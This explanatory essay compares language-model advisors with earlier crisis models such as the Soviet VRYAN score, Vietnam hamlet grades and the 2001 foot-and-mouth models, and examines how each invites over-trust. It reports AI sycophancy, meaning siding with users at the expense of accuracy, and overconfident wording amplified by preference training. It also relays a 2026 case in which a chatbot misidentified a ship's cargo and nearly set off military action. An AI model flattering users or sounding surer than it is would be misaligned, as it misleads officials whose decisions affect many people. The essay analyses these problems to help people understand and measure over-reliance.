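# Language-model advisors and earlier crisis decision models: how each invites over-trust

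## The two kinds of advisor and what over-trust means

Governments have used computer models in wars, epidemics and nuclear standoffs since the early Cold War. A crisis decision model is a program that specialists build for one kind of problem. It turns specified inputs and assumptions into figures for leaders to act on in a crisis. Some of these models project hospital demand in a pandemic. Another, the Soviet VRYAN program, rated Soviet strength against that of the United States in the 1980s.

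Since about 2023, officials have also been able to consult large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in reply to almost any question. A language-model advisor is a large language model that someone consults for an assessment or a recommendation. Leaders trusted some of the older models more than was justified. Whether language models make over-trust more likely depends partly on how each kind of advisor produces an answer and partly on what counts as over-trust.

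### How a crisis decision model produces a figure

Suppose a health minister wants to know how many people a new virus will infect if the government does nothing. A modelling team first chooses its inputs, chiefly the number of people whom each case infects at the start (the basic reproduction number, R0). It then states its assumptions, for instance that everybody mixes with everybody else at the same rate and that recovery brings immunity. The simplest standard model, SIR, splits a population of N people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R), and moves them along at these rates:

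dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person passes the virus on, γ is the rate of recovery, and R0 = β/γ. If nearly everyone starts out susceptible, the share z of the population that catches the virus before the epidemic ends solves the equation z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z). An R0 of 1.5 gives 58%, and an R0 of 2.5 gives 89%. The team takes the figure to the minister, usually with a range and a list of caveats, but some of the caveats are lost in the meeting.

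Other crisis models use scoring rules instead of differential equations. Analysts rate a set of indicators, and the program multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. With either kind of model, a critic could in principle read everything that determines the figure. Someone who thinks 2.5 is too high can change it to 1.5 and see the answer fall by 31 percentage points. Modellers call this sensitivity analysis when they systematically change the inputs to see which ones most affect the output. These checks do not make the figure right, because if people do not mix evenly, 89% is wrong even when the arithmetic is exact.

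### How a language model produces an answer

A language model starts from text. In pre-training, engineers feed a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers) an enormous quantity of books, web pages and code, and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so as to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

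which amounts to raising the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Accurate statements become probable because people often write them, or because they help to predict other text. That covers a great deal of what is true, and some of what is false.

The network at this stage continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example conversations and then on human preferences. In the usual method, raters see a pair of answers, A and B, to the same question and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r such that

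P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

and developers adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. The method passes on whatever the raters happen to like. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review of the research on relying too much on language models, note that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. Preference training can also amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. Developers of recent models add a further round of training on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code. Few questions in a diplomatic crisis come with an answer key.

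The official then types a question, the prompt. The chatbot's software usually adds instructions from the developer, and sometimes documents or search results. The model uses all this text to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a different answer on the next run. If the word that determines the assessment has a 0.6 probability of being "likely" and a 0.3 probability of being "unlikely", about three runs in ten will produce "unlikely", in equally fluent prose.

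Many current language models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before or with the answer, and some can run a calculation while producing the answer. A percentage in the answer may come from such a calculation. Otherwise, the model generates it token by token, like the words around it, and a sceptic has no explicit input, such as R0, to change.

### What differs between them

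| | Crisis decision model | Language-model advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A figure or a range | Prose, sometimes with figures in it |
| Scope | One kind of problem | Almost any question |
| Route to the answer | Inputs, assumptions and rules that a critic can list | Billions of learned numbers; the written reasoning may not match the computation |
| Influence of the user | Through the choice of inputs | Through wording, stated opinions and everything earlier in the conversation |
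| People in between | A team that runs the model and presents the result | Often nobody |

The contrast between the two kinds of advisor is less clear in practice. Ministers can press a modelling team to choose an input that favours the result they want, and some crisis models are secret or too complicated for any outsider to follow. But that input still appears in the model's list of inputs, while a leading question to a chatbot can be found only if somebody keeps the conversation and thinks to read it.

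An episode from the spring of 2026 involved several of these features. CNN reported it that September, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays the account. A US special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials realised that the threat did not exist, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

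CNN relied on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned had made an official statement, so the details may change. If they are correct, the second use of AI did as much damage as the first, because more senior readers received a document formatted like one that specialists had checked.

### Trust, reliance and how researchers measure them

Over-trust is the belief that an advisor is more reliable than it is on the question asked. Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they mostly measure behavior. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that trust and reliance should be kept separate, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, an aide with ten minutes to finish a briefing may paste in a paragraph from the advisor that she half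 doubts. If the paragraph is wrong, she has over-relied on the advisor, but this is only some evidence that she over-trusts it.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is one cause of over-reliance. People may also do the opposite and abandon an accurate algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015, and it has its own literature.

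Calibration, by contrast, is a property of the advisor. It is how closely the advisor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated advisor is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence, so a user can rely on its firm answers and discount its hesitant ones. The same habit misleads the user when the advisor is badly calibrated.

For questions with a right answer, researchers can work with a pair of rates:

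over-reliance = P(follow | advice wrong)

under-reliance = P(reject | advice right)

Suppose an analyst gets advice on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the advice is right on 80 of them. She follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so her under-reliance is 4/80, or 5%, and her over-reliance is 15/20, or 75%. Despite this high over-reliance, she answers 81 questions correctly (the 76, plus the 5 where she rejected wrong advice), one more than if she had always followed the advice.

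If she had an advisor that was wrong on only 5 questions in 100 and trusted it completely, her over-reliance would rise to 100%, but her errors from following bad advice would fall from 15 to 5. The damage depends on the product P(advice wrong) × P(follow | advice wrong) and on how serious each error is, so neither an over-reliance rate nor an accuracy score is enough by itself to show whether an advisor does harm. A single error of the kind in the Chinese ship case could outweigh years of time saved on paperwork.

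There is a further snag. If the analyst would have answered "yes" anyway, her agreement with the advisor is not reliance. Experimenters therefore often ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, and count how often people change their answer to adopt the advice (the switch fraction). For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves as a share of the distance to the advice:

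weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A national security official puts the chance that a rival will mobilise at 30%. A language model gives 80%, and she revises her estimate to 70%. Her weight of advice is (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 40/50 = 0.8. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway towards it, and 1 that she adopted it fully.

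Weight of advice works badly as a measure when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the model had said 32% and the official had accepted it, her weight of advice would be 1, even though she moved only two points. This is a problem for studying sycophancy, because a user who tells the model what she thinks and gets much the same answer back may hardly change her estimate but become far more confident in it. Ibrahim and colleagues list people's confidence in their final answer among the things worth recording alongside reliance, and with an agreeable advisor it may be the more informative measure.

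### When heavy reliance is too heavy

Is 0.8 too much? The formula cannot settle it, because the answer depends on how good the advice is compared with the official's own judgment. Statisticians have a simple result for the case where both sets of estimates are right on average and their errors are independent. If the official's errors have a standard deviation of σ_own and the advisor's a standard deviation of σ_adv, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

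w* = σ_own² / (σ_own² + σ_adv²)

If she typically misses by 20 points and the advisor by 10, w* = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, so her heavy reliance was exactly right. If the advisor also misses by 20 points, w* is 0.5 and she should have stopped at 55%, so over-trust moved her estimate 15 points too far.

Giving an advisor's estimate a weight of 0.8 is thus right if the advisor's errors are half the size of one's own, and excessive only if they are larger. Because over-reliance depends on how accurate the advisor generally is, one bad outcome is weak evidence of it. An official who follows advice that she correctly takes to be 95% reliable will still go wrong one time in twenty. Counting case by case would class those errors as over-reliance, even though she trusted the advisor exactly as much as she should have.

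The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. An official and a language model may both have relied on the same mistaken press reports, and a sycophantic model's answer partly repeats the official's own view. In either case, their agreement is weaker evidence that the official is right than it appears to be.

These laboratory measures are hard to apply in a crisis. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why they are difficult to use with language models even in ordinary settings: advice may be spread across a long conversation, an answer may be sound in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and an answer may give arguments for both options without recommending either. They propose measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft, tracking its influence from turn to turn, and planting errors to see which users check. These methods seem workable in an exercise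 or a war game.

Another of their proposals counts reliance on the model as over-reliance if it fails to bring the desired result. This test fits crises poorly, because a well-calibrated 80% forecast is still wrong one time in five, and the absence of a war reveals little about whether the advice to fear one was sound.

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little evidence from outside the laboratory. They had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counted an entry as over-reliance when all three agreed. Such incidents became more numerous between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. The rise may therefore be due more to growth in the number of people using AI than to any change in how readily they believe it.

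### How widely governments use language models in 2026

The US Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025) publishes the most usage figures. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, at first Google's Gemini and since the end of August 2026 also ChatGPT and Grok. The portal passed one million unique users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By 31 August the department counted over 1.7 million, out of more than 3 million personnel. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, gave the same total in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, and said about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He said roughly 80,000 people in the department used it at all before the current administration.

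Other official claims are hard to reconcile with these. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, spoke in June of one and a half million people using AI "every day". Two days after Mazol's talk, the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a weekly figure larger than Mazol's count of everyone who had ever used the portal. Mazol's figure of half a million is probably the safest guide to regular use.

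Civilian governments have tried similar tools. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months at the end of 2024, to use for tasks such as drafting and summarising.

Most of this is office work too. The department's own examples for Grok are market research and supply chains, so the user counts show how familiar these advisors have become but give little indication of how often anyone asks them about a war. The department's policy goes beyond office work. In the memorandum of 9 January 2026 that set the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of the strategy's seven lead projects covers AI for decision support, from campaign planning to the strike itself, and another is GenAI.mil, for all three million staff at every level of classification. Fudan University's *Drawing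 the Line* (2026) recounts that in May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their most advanced AI on classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making".

American media reported that the US military used Claude around the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Euronews that he believes the tasks were fairly mundane, such as analysing satellite images, with humans interpreting the results. The political theorist Elke Schwarz said the military was in a "trial phase".

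Hegseth's memorandum treats adoption rates as decisive and makes future funding depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". Usage figures do not measure how often staff follow wrong answers. The memorandum also lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It requires new models to reach users within 30 days of public release, which leaves staff little time to learn where each one tends to fail.

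The official descriptions encourage trust. In its launch announcement, the Department of War claimed that connecting Gemini to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable", but the passage gives no error rate. The Air Force's Personnel Center told staff in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that three chatbots offer "a first, second and third opinion". But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so three matching answers may be much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

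## How earlier numerical models came to be over-trusted

Three governments relied on numerical models when a mistake could have done great harm: the Soviet Union in the nuclear standoff of the early 1980s, the United States in Vietnam, and Britain in the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. In each case, people in or close to the government doubted the figures, but their superiors kept using them.

### The KGB's score for Soviet strength

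Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet VRYAN program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Its members read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015 with many passages still blacked out. The board never saw the program's data, so its account rests on intelligence reporting.

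The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed the VRYAN program (from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack") in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without such a program.

The program drew on a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The Board understood these to reflect the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

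The program turned all this into a score for Soviet power on a scale that fixed American power at 100. Its experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the politicians that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received results monthly.

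The exact formula is unknown, but a score on such a scale behaves like a ratio:

score = 100 × Soviet power / US power

The score expresses Soviet power as a percentage of American power, so it falls when the United States grows stronger, even if the Soviet Union has lost nothing. If Soviet power is 60 units and American power is 100, the score is 60. If American power then grows by a third, the score drops to 45. A Politburo member who saw only the score could not tell Soviet decline from American growth, although they call for different responses.

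The larger weakness was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The program could at best estimate relative strength, and no amount of data on budgets or missiles would test whether superiority leads to attack. There was already reason to doubt this assumption, because the United States had held a nuclear monopoly until 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union.

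The estimate of Soviet weakness may have been fair. The Board cited American simulations approximating VRYAN, which suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. A program can thus compute a quantity roughly correctly and still mislead people about the question they care about, which here was what the Americans intended to do.

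The Board suspected that such a score appealed to the top Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the program seemed to offer a scientific measure of a confusing situation. This is a plausible guess, but the report cites no leader who gave that reason.

According to one claim, whose source is concealed in the released text, the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of VRYAN's score falling below 40. The same report says that the program apparently had no connection to military operational plans, that there was no evidence of contingency plans based on its results, and that its influence on the Politburo was "not clear". A score five points above the threshold therefore does not show that the Soviet Union was close to attacking.

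### From a forecast to a search for evidence

In early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate of world trends, and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, describes this as a long-range forecast that the leadership reacted to as if the danger were immediate. That May the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed conference of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He ordered the KGB and Soviet military intelligence to look for signs of it.

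This search has the same name as the computer program, though most historians shorten it to RYAN or RYaN. The program computed a score from weighted data, while intelligence officers conducted the search using a list of things to watch.

Andropov wanted the list ready by November 1981, although the KGB institute that had to write it asked for more time. Some field officers thought the haste produced badly conceived requirements. Moscow asked for military plans and for reports on the movement of gold on Wall Street, high-grade jewellery and rare paintings. Officers in London had to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. By the mid-1980s the KGB's catalogue had 292 indicators, including some about the White House parking lot, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer of files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry.

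Fischer suggests that the KGB was reusing lessons from Hitler's surprise attack of 1941. Mass slaughter of cattle and stockpiling of oil make sense as warnings of a war that takes weeks to prepare, but they are much weaker signs of a missile strike, since about a third of American strategic forces were always on alert.

In February 1983 Moscow told its stations in NATO countries to report on these requirements every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. The Board found that none of the political officers working on the subject in London believed an attack was close, and that two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

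In March 1984 the head of the London station ordered another alarming report, this time on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The station had found the story in a British newspaper but sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. Since the list included blood drives, the station also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters praised as especially interesting.

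Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, described a vicious circle. Headquarters feared an attack and asked for signs of one. Officers who did not share the fear reported whatever matched the list. They usually left out their specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell when an alarming item came from a newspaper. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

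Probability theory shows where the mistake lies. When a report arrives, the odds that an attack is coming should change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(report | attack coming) / P(report | no attack coming)

An officer who must file something every fortnight will find a suitable story whether or not an attack is coming. His report is about equally likely either way, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. But suppose an analyst in Moscow thinks such a report is twice as likely if an attack is coming, and treats ten of them as independent. He multiplies the odds of an attack by 2 ten times, or by 1,024 in total. Although he has learned almost nothing about the United States, his estimate of the probability of an attack rises from one in a thousand to slightly more than one in two.

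It is uncertain how much of this went through the computer. The Board says that even innocuous items from public sources reached the database. But in the East German files, Fischer found no sign that the KGB had given the 292 indicators numerical weights, and he found references to software problems that apparently nobody solved. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, doubted that Soviet plans for computer applications would succeed. There is therefore much better evidence that the loop ran through people reading cables than that it ran through the score.

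### How real the war scare was

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter and adopted a 30-minute readiness time. The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found the depth of their concern hard to gauge.

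US intelligence analysts had taken the opposite view. In May and August 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board criticised them for explaining away facts that did not fit. The analysts reached their conclusion without any computer score, so this kind of overconfidence can occur without a model.

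Historians still disagree about how close the superpowers came to nuclear war. Kaplan (2021) wrote in *Apocalypse Averted* that newly released State Department documents showed they had come closer than historians had known. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYaN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" during the exercise and for years afterwards. Fraise (2023), reviewing the scholarship in *Able Archer*, describes a split between analysts who believe there was a near miss and revisionists who think the danger has been seriously overstated.

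The sceptics have good documentary evidence. In 1981 Andropov told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. This is hard to reconcile with what he told the KGB conference the same year. Perhaps he wanted his officers to look for an attack that he thought unlikely. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo in May 1983 that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

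In 1997 Fischer judged that the Soviet fears were largely genuine. He later admitted, in his contribution to Schaefer and colleagues, that the stark tone of the KGB cables had mesmerised him and most other commentators. He still thinks the leaders were afraid, but no longer that they were "shaking in their boots".

The timing also counts against the idea that the score drove policy. The score of 45, which put the Soviet Union close to the critical threshold, dates from 1984. If Soviet leaders had believed it, they should have been as frightened as ever, yet by the middle of that year KGB officers in London and Moscow noticed that the sense of urgency was fading. The Board thought the most important reason was probably that the attack the leaders had expected for more than two years had not come.

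The evidence of over-trust is better for KGB headquarters, where staff praised a report about blood donors. The search also continued after the fear had passed. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division for it, with 300 planned positions, and its monthly reports ran until at least April 1989. The report from September 1987 discussed the elimination of NATO missiles, although its title was about indicators of a sudden nuclear missile attack.

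### Letter grades for Vietnamese hamlets

VRYAN was secret, but American officials quoted the results of the Hamlet Evaluation System in public. In 1966 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the CIA for a better way to measure "pacification", the effort to bring the South Vietnamese countryside under the government's control. Body counts and battle reports did not show who controlled a village. The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967.

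Each month, the American military adviser in each district filled in forms that used 18 indicators to rate every hamlet not under enemy control. Nine covered security, including enemy military activity and the strength of local defences, and nine covered development, including schools, health care and local administration. The adviser gave each indicator a letter from A, the best, to E. The system averaged these ratings into a grade for the hamlet. Hamlets under Viet Cong control received a V.

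South Vietnam had more than 12,000 hamlets, so an adviser might have about fifty to grade every month. Few advisers spoke good Vietnamese, and few could visit every hamlet, so they relied heavily on the Vietnamese district chief, who had his own reasons to report improvement. The adviser had such reasons too, since pacification was his job and his grades served as an informal report on his own work.

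The averaging could hide poor security, which a general needed to know about. An adviser might give a hamlet nine Ds for security and nine Bs for development. With A worth 5 points and E worth 1, the average would be (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3, or a C. Officials counted the people in A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure", so a hamlet with a new school and a good clinic could count as secure in the national total even though its adviser had rated its security as poor.

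In late 1967 the Johnson administration, which was trying to persuade Americans that the war was going well, publicised a figure showing that about 67% of South Vietnam's population lived in relative security. The Tet offensive began at the end of January 1968, with attacks on cities and towns across the country, and the figure fell to about 60%. The offensive showed that the figure was a poor guide to the enemy's strength, although officials had offered it as evidence that they were winning. It did not prove the underlying hamlet grades wrong, because they had never been a forecast and Tet struck mainly at towns.

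Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, valued the system as a way to find trouble spots. The Simulmatics Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, judged it broadly sound for following national trends in a 1968 evaluation. If advisers exaggerate by about the same amount every month, the trend can be accurate even though the level is too high. But if pressure for good news grows and they exaggerate more each month, the reported trend will look better than the real one. Gregory Daddis, a historian and former army officer, argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the army collected masses of such data without learning from them whether it was winning.

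In 1970 the designers changed the forms. Advisers answered more specific questions about conditions in the hamlet, and the computer calculated the grades with weights that the advisers did not know. This made it harder to aim for a particular grade, but also harder for the person who knew the hamlet to dispute it.

### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Britain confirmed the first case in an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, on 20 February 2001. The government banned the movement of livestock three days later and slaughtered infected herds, but cases kept rising. In March its chief scientific adviser, David King, brought together several modelling teams. One was at Imperial College London and included Neil Ferguson, who later led the college's COVID-19 modelling. Another included researchers from Cambridge and Edinburgh, and a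 third worked with the government's Veterinary Laboratories Agency.

The models differed in their mathematics, but each treated the farm, rather than the animal, as the unit that catches and passes on the disease. In all of them, the risk that one farm infected another fell with the distance between them. Modellers estimated how fast it fell using the work of investigators who tried to trace each infection to its source. If an infected farm infects more than one other farm on average, the epidemic grows.

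The modellers concluded that the existing measures were too weak or too slow. In late March the government adopted a rule to slaughter the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. The cull on neighbouring farms, called the contiguous cull, killed many healthy animals because vets did not wait for signs of disease. By official counts, more than six million animals died in the epidemic, including those the government killed for welfare reasons because farmers could not move or feed them.

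In *Use and Abuse of Mathematical Models* (2006), the veterinary scientists Paul Kitching, Michael Thrusfield and Nick Taylor put the number of animal deaths in the 2001 UK foot-and-mouth epidemic at about ten million and said that "unvalidated" models had driven the policy. They argued that the traditional measures were already working, and that the epidemic had peaked before the contiguous cull of neighbouring farms could have had much effect. The data were also open to criticism, because investigators often could not establish how the virus had reached a farm and recorded the infection as local spread. A model that converts such records into a risk based on distance will tend to favour killing the neighbours' animals, even if the virus travelled on a lorry or a vet's boots.

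The modellers had a reasonable defence. Separate teams using different methods had found that the epidemic was still growing, and ministers could not wait for perfect data while cases mounted. Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson (2001, *Science*) predicted that slaughtering infected herds faster would slow the epidemic, but that controlling it quickly would require more drastic measures around each outbreak. A neighbouring farm may already be passing on the virus by the time its animals look ill. Cases did fall after the end of March.

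The disagreement is about how much each measure contributed. Suppose an infected farm infects 1.4 others. Control measures must then prevent more than 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%, of those infections for the epidemic to shrink. If the movement ban and faster slaughter prevent 35% on their own, the figure drops to 0.91 and the epidemic shrinks without a contiguous cull, though more slowly. If they prevent 20%, the figure stays at 1.12 and the epidemic shrinks only because of the cull. Britain introduced the measures within weeks of each other, so the fall in cases is consistent with both accounts.

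Foot-and-mouth is the weakest of the three examples of over-trust because the models may have been right. The critics' stronger argument is that ministers ordered an enormous slaughter based on models that nobody had yet tested against a comparable epidemic.

### What the cases share and what limited the damage

In all three cases, numbers that depended on somebody's judgement came to look like measurements. A KGB expert decided how much weight to give currency reserves, and an American major decided whether a hamlet rated a B or a C. Once a computer had combined thousands of such decisions, a reader saw a figure such as 45 or 67% and could not tell which decisions had been guesses. Averaging reduces random errors, but if every adviser is a little too optimistic, adding another thousand hamlets leaves the result just as optimistic. The foot-and-mouth modellers estimated their main quantities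 from data, but some of those data were investigators' best guesses about where an infection came from.

Superiors' wishes shaped the inputs in Moscow and Vietnam, though in opposite directions. KGB headquarters rewarded alarming reports and received them, while the American command wanted progress and received better hamlet grades. Subordinates did not have to lie to produce these results, since the London officers sent true stories about blood donors and an adviser could honestly give a doubtful hamlet the higher of two grades. The foot-and-mouth case fits this pattern poorly, because Kitching and his colleagues accused the modellers of scientific opportunism, not of bending the inputs to please a minister.

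Outside review came late or not at all. No independent expert could examine VRYAN. Simulmatics delivered its evaluation of the hamlet grades after the administration had used them to argue that the war was going well, and the Imperial team's paper appeared in *Science* after the cull had begun. The British teams could compare their results with each other, but they used much the same farm records, so their agreement was weak evidence that the records were accurate.

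The models were narrow, which limited the harm they could do. VRYAN produced one kind of score, and a Politburo member could not ask it to draft an order, choose a target or explain why the Americans would attack. He needed people for that, and some of them might object. A fixed output also made failure easier to notice, since a leader who had heard for two years that an attack was likely could see that none had come.

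Each model also had critics who knew its weak points, but they helped only when they reached someone with the power to act. At the end of April 2001 the British government let vets spare some cattle on farms next to infected ones. The London KGB officers, by contrast, complained to the head of their station and went on filing reports. Gordievsky told the British instead, and according to Fischer, Margaret Thatcher tried to use the Soviets' alarm to change how Ronald Reagan thought about the Soviet Union.

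## Confident prose and numbers as signs of credibility

Most people who received VRYAN's score or read the hamlet percentages could not check them, so they judged the figures partly by their precise, technical form. Readers of a chatbot's answer mainly have its clear sentences, assured tone and ample supporting detail to go by. All three can affect belief, but an emphatic tone seems to matter less than the amount of detail.

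### Why text that is easy to read seems true

Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. In the standard account, a sentence that is easy to read feels familiar, and the reader takes that feeling as evidence that the claim is true. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people learn to do this from experience because ease and truth usually go together.

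Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read, even without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

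The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues put the effect of repeating a statement at 0.49. If truth ratings follow a bell curve, an easy statement would be rated higher than a hard one about 54% of the time, and a repeated statement higher than a new one about 64% of the time. *Processing of veracity cues* points out that most of the research concerns repetition and little of it covers how a text looks.

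In 2006, Daniel Oppenheimer replaced ordinary words in application essays with longer synonyms, and readers rated the more complicated versions lower. In another experiment, people who read the simpler of two translations of Descartes thought the author more intelligent than readers of the other translation did. But when he printed a text with visibly low toner, readers seem to have blamed the printer, and they rated the author slightly higher than readers of a normal copy did. This fits the point in *The Trajectory of Truth* that people may discount the feeling of ease when its source is obvious.

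Some related findings failed to replicate. In 2007 Adam Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues reported that students solved more trick math questions when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. So making a chatbot's text harder to read probably would not make officials read it more critically.

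Taking clear writing as a sign of accuracy works less well with language models than with people. Suppose that 70% of the briefings a minister receives are accurate. Suppose also that 60% of the accurate ones are clearly written but only 40% of the inaccurate ones, because people who understand a subject tend to explain it better. The chance that a clear briefing is accurate is then

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 78%

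A language model writes clearly whether it is right or wrong, so if it is right 70% of the time, its clear answers are also right 70% of the time. If a minister's staff are right 78% of the time when they write clearly, and she trusts the model's clear answers as much as theirs, she will overestimate the model's accuracy by eight percentage points.

### Assured advisers

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. In a 2004 study, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two financial advisers who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, although the other was better calibrated.

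Treating confidence as a sign of credibility makes some sense between people, because an adviser who is sure of everything will eventually be wrong, and people who remember the mistake will trust that adviser less. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one until they learned that each had made a mistake. The confident witness then lost more credibility, because the hesitant one had been unsure about the detail that turned out to be wrong.

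This correction depends on people finding out about errors and connecting them with the adviser. An official often learns only weeks later whether a chatbot's assessment was right, if she learns at all, and by then she may have asked it hundreds of other questions. The model also has no career to lose by sounding sure, and training may have made it sound surer because raters preferred confident answers.

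### Confident wording in chatbot answers

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how people react to this kind of wording. Bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair, answered difficult geography questions in both languages. They saw only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The researchers also had three models answer thousands of exam questions and counted how often answers worded with strong confidence were wrong.

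| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Rathi and his colleagues call the product the over-reliance risk, an estimate of how often a strongly worded answer is both wrong and believed. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. These are rough estimates, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Real users also see the whole answer and can sometimes tell that it is wrong.

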